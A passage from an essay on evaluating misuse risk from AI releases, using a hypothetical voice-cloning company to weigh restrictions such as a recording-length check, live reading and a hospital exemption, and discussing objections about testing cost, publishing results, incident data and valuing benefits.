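| Require both, with a hospital exemption | 2.55 | 0.35 | +2.20 |

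Compared with an unrestricted release, the live reading alone prevents $5.25 million of harm and costs $1.69 million in benefits. Anderljung and Hazell's ratio is therefore 3.1, well above 1. Yet the company would do slightly better by keeping the old model. The ratio shows whether a restriction improves a release, so the company must separately check whether the restricted release is better than no release.

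The company decides to release the model with both requirements and the hospital exemption. It does not publish the weights, because users could then remove the checks. The company is least confident in its estimate of the number of new attackers, and this option depends less on that estimate than an unrestricted release does. If there were 1,000 new attackers instead of 400, an unrestricted release would lose $12 million, while the chosen option would still gain $2.2 million as long as the length check worked.

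The length of recording needed fell from 30 seconds to three in 18 months. The next important threshold is about one second, because a fraudster could then call the target and record them saying hello. If the rate holds, the requirement will reach that level in eight to nine months, so the company plans to test again in six. It will test sooner if a rival launches a simple website that needs only three seconds. In that case, the 30-second rule would prevent less harm, and the company might drop it.

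The company also predicts that any fraud it can trace to its service will involve people with at least 30 seconds of speech online. If investigators find cases where the only recording was a short voicemail greeting, someone is getting around the rule. The company marks its audio and keeps records so that investigators can trace it. Anderljung and Hazell favour such measures because they barely affect legitimate users, but note that a database of outputs raises privacy concerns.

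### Objections to the procedure

Testing several groups at several levels costs more than a single test. In biology, where laboratory trials are slow and expensive, nobody could run the full procedure for every release. OpenAI already uses automated tests for all the models its framework covers and saves slower studies, such as laboratory trials, for cases that need more evidence. An evaluator could likewise run automated tests at every input level and recruit people only where the results are close to a threshold. Small developers would still struggle to do this. Exempting those that make voice and image models would be a mistake, since a small company can reduce an input requirement as much as a large one can. Shared test recordings and outside testing services would help more than an exemption.

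Detailed results could also help attackers, because a group held back by a single shortage could learn from them what to look for. Ovadya and Whittlestone call this an attention hazard, but point out that public concern may persuade telephone companies and platforms to act. How much to publish should depend on what attackers already know. Fraudsters have known for years that short clips work, so a voice company reveals little by publishing its results. In biology, evaluators could publish their methods and overall conclusions and show the details only to vetted reviewers. Anthropic has a similar arrangement for its risk reports. It discloses where it has redacted the public version and, in some cases, must give outside reviewers an almost complete copy.

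Weak incident data is a more serious problem. If the FBI and FTC do not record whose voice a fraudster imitated, the company in the example can check its prediction only against cases that reach it, and those may be too few to show anything for a year or more. Investigators could follow up a random sample of fraud reports, asking how much of the imitated person's speech was public and what software the fraudster used. This would cost less than improving every report and be more useful than another national total. Until someone does this, a lack of reported misuse is weak evidence, and developers should not relax their restrictions on that basis alone.

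People will also disagree about how to weigh the benefits. The example values a recovered voice at $5,000, which many patients would find insulting. Evaluators cannot settle this disagreement, but they can calculate how high the value would have to be to change the decision. With the other figures unchanged, an unrestricted release would be better than the chosen option only if each recovered voice were worth more than about $100,000. Anyone who values it that highly has a good reason to want the remaining 60 people served, but the company could probably serve them more safely by confirming their identity another way than by opening three-second cloning to everyone.
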